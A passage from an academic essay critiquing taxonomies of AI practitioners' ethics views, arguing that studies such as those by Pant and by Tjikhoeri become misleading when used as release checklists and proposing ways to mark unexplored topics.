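Each cause of an omission has a different remedy. If the question was too narrow, researchers can ask an open one before they show any list. If the wrong people took part, researchers have to recruit others, which is slower and sometimes requires a translator or a company's permission. If participants had a fair chance to raise a subject and didn't, researchers should report that as a finding. None of these remedies helps when an analyst puts a remark in a category that hides its subject, as could easily happen to Coxon's.

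### When a partial list becomes a checklist

A taxonomy of practitioners' views is meant to report what practitioners think, so researchers can fairly defend leaving out subjects that practitioners don't raise. If engineers say nothing about annotators' pay, adding a category for it would make the taxonomy less accurate. Similarly, it would be unfair to blame Pant and colleagues for leaving out app users, because their title limits the paper to the practitioner's view.

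This defence works as long as the claims stay within the group that took part. It is weaker when a paper draws on participants who are mostly in the United States and Europe and calls them simply "AI practitioners". It fails when a team uses the taxonomy as a checklist of what matters, because the team is then relying on one group's opinions to decide what to look for and will probably miss whatever that group missed.

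A description of practitioners' views can easily become a checklist, and researchers often encourage this. Pant and colleagues write that their findings will help development teams understand AI ethics better, not just understand other practitioners better. Tjikhoeri and colleagues offer their sixteen concerns as a "checklist for practitioners before software release". A team could work through all sixteen without considering military customers, the people who labelled the data, or the values that the researchers had removed because app users were unlikely to write about them. It was sensible to leave those values out of a study of app reviews, but that doesn't justify a developer ignoring them.

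Every usable checklist leaves things out, and checking sixteen concerns is better than checking none. Teams can also adapt a list to their own needs. Deng and colleagues describe data scientists and product managers who customise the items on fairness checklists for their own work. But people can add only the items they think of, and they have the same blind spots as the practitioners whose interviews produced the list.

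Interviewing more practitioners wouldn't remove this problem, because even a complete account of every engineer's views on ethics wouldn't show whether those views are right. If every engineer considered surveillance harmless, for example, a perfect taxonomy of their views would have no category for surveillance.

Researchers could make misuse of their taxonomies less likely by explaining why some cells are empty. Pant and colleagues, for example, report no needs or challenges related to users, and a reader can't tell whether interviewers asked about them. A taxonomy could use one mark for subjects nobody asked about and another for subjects that participants had a real opportunity to raise but didn't. Researchers who did their own interviews already have this information. This would be harder in a review of published studies, because reviewers can't know what interviewers asked unless the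 original papers print their questions.
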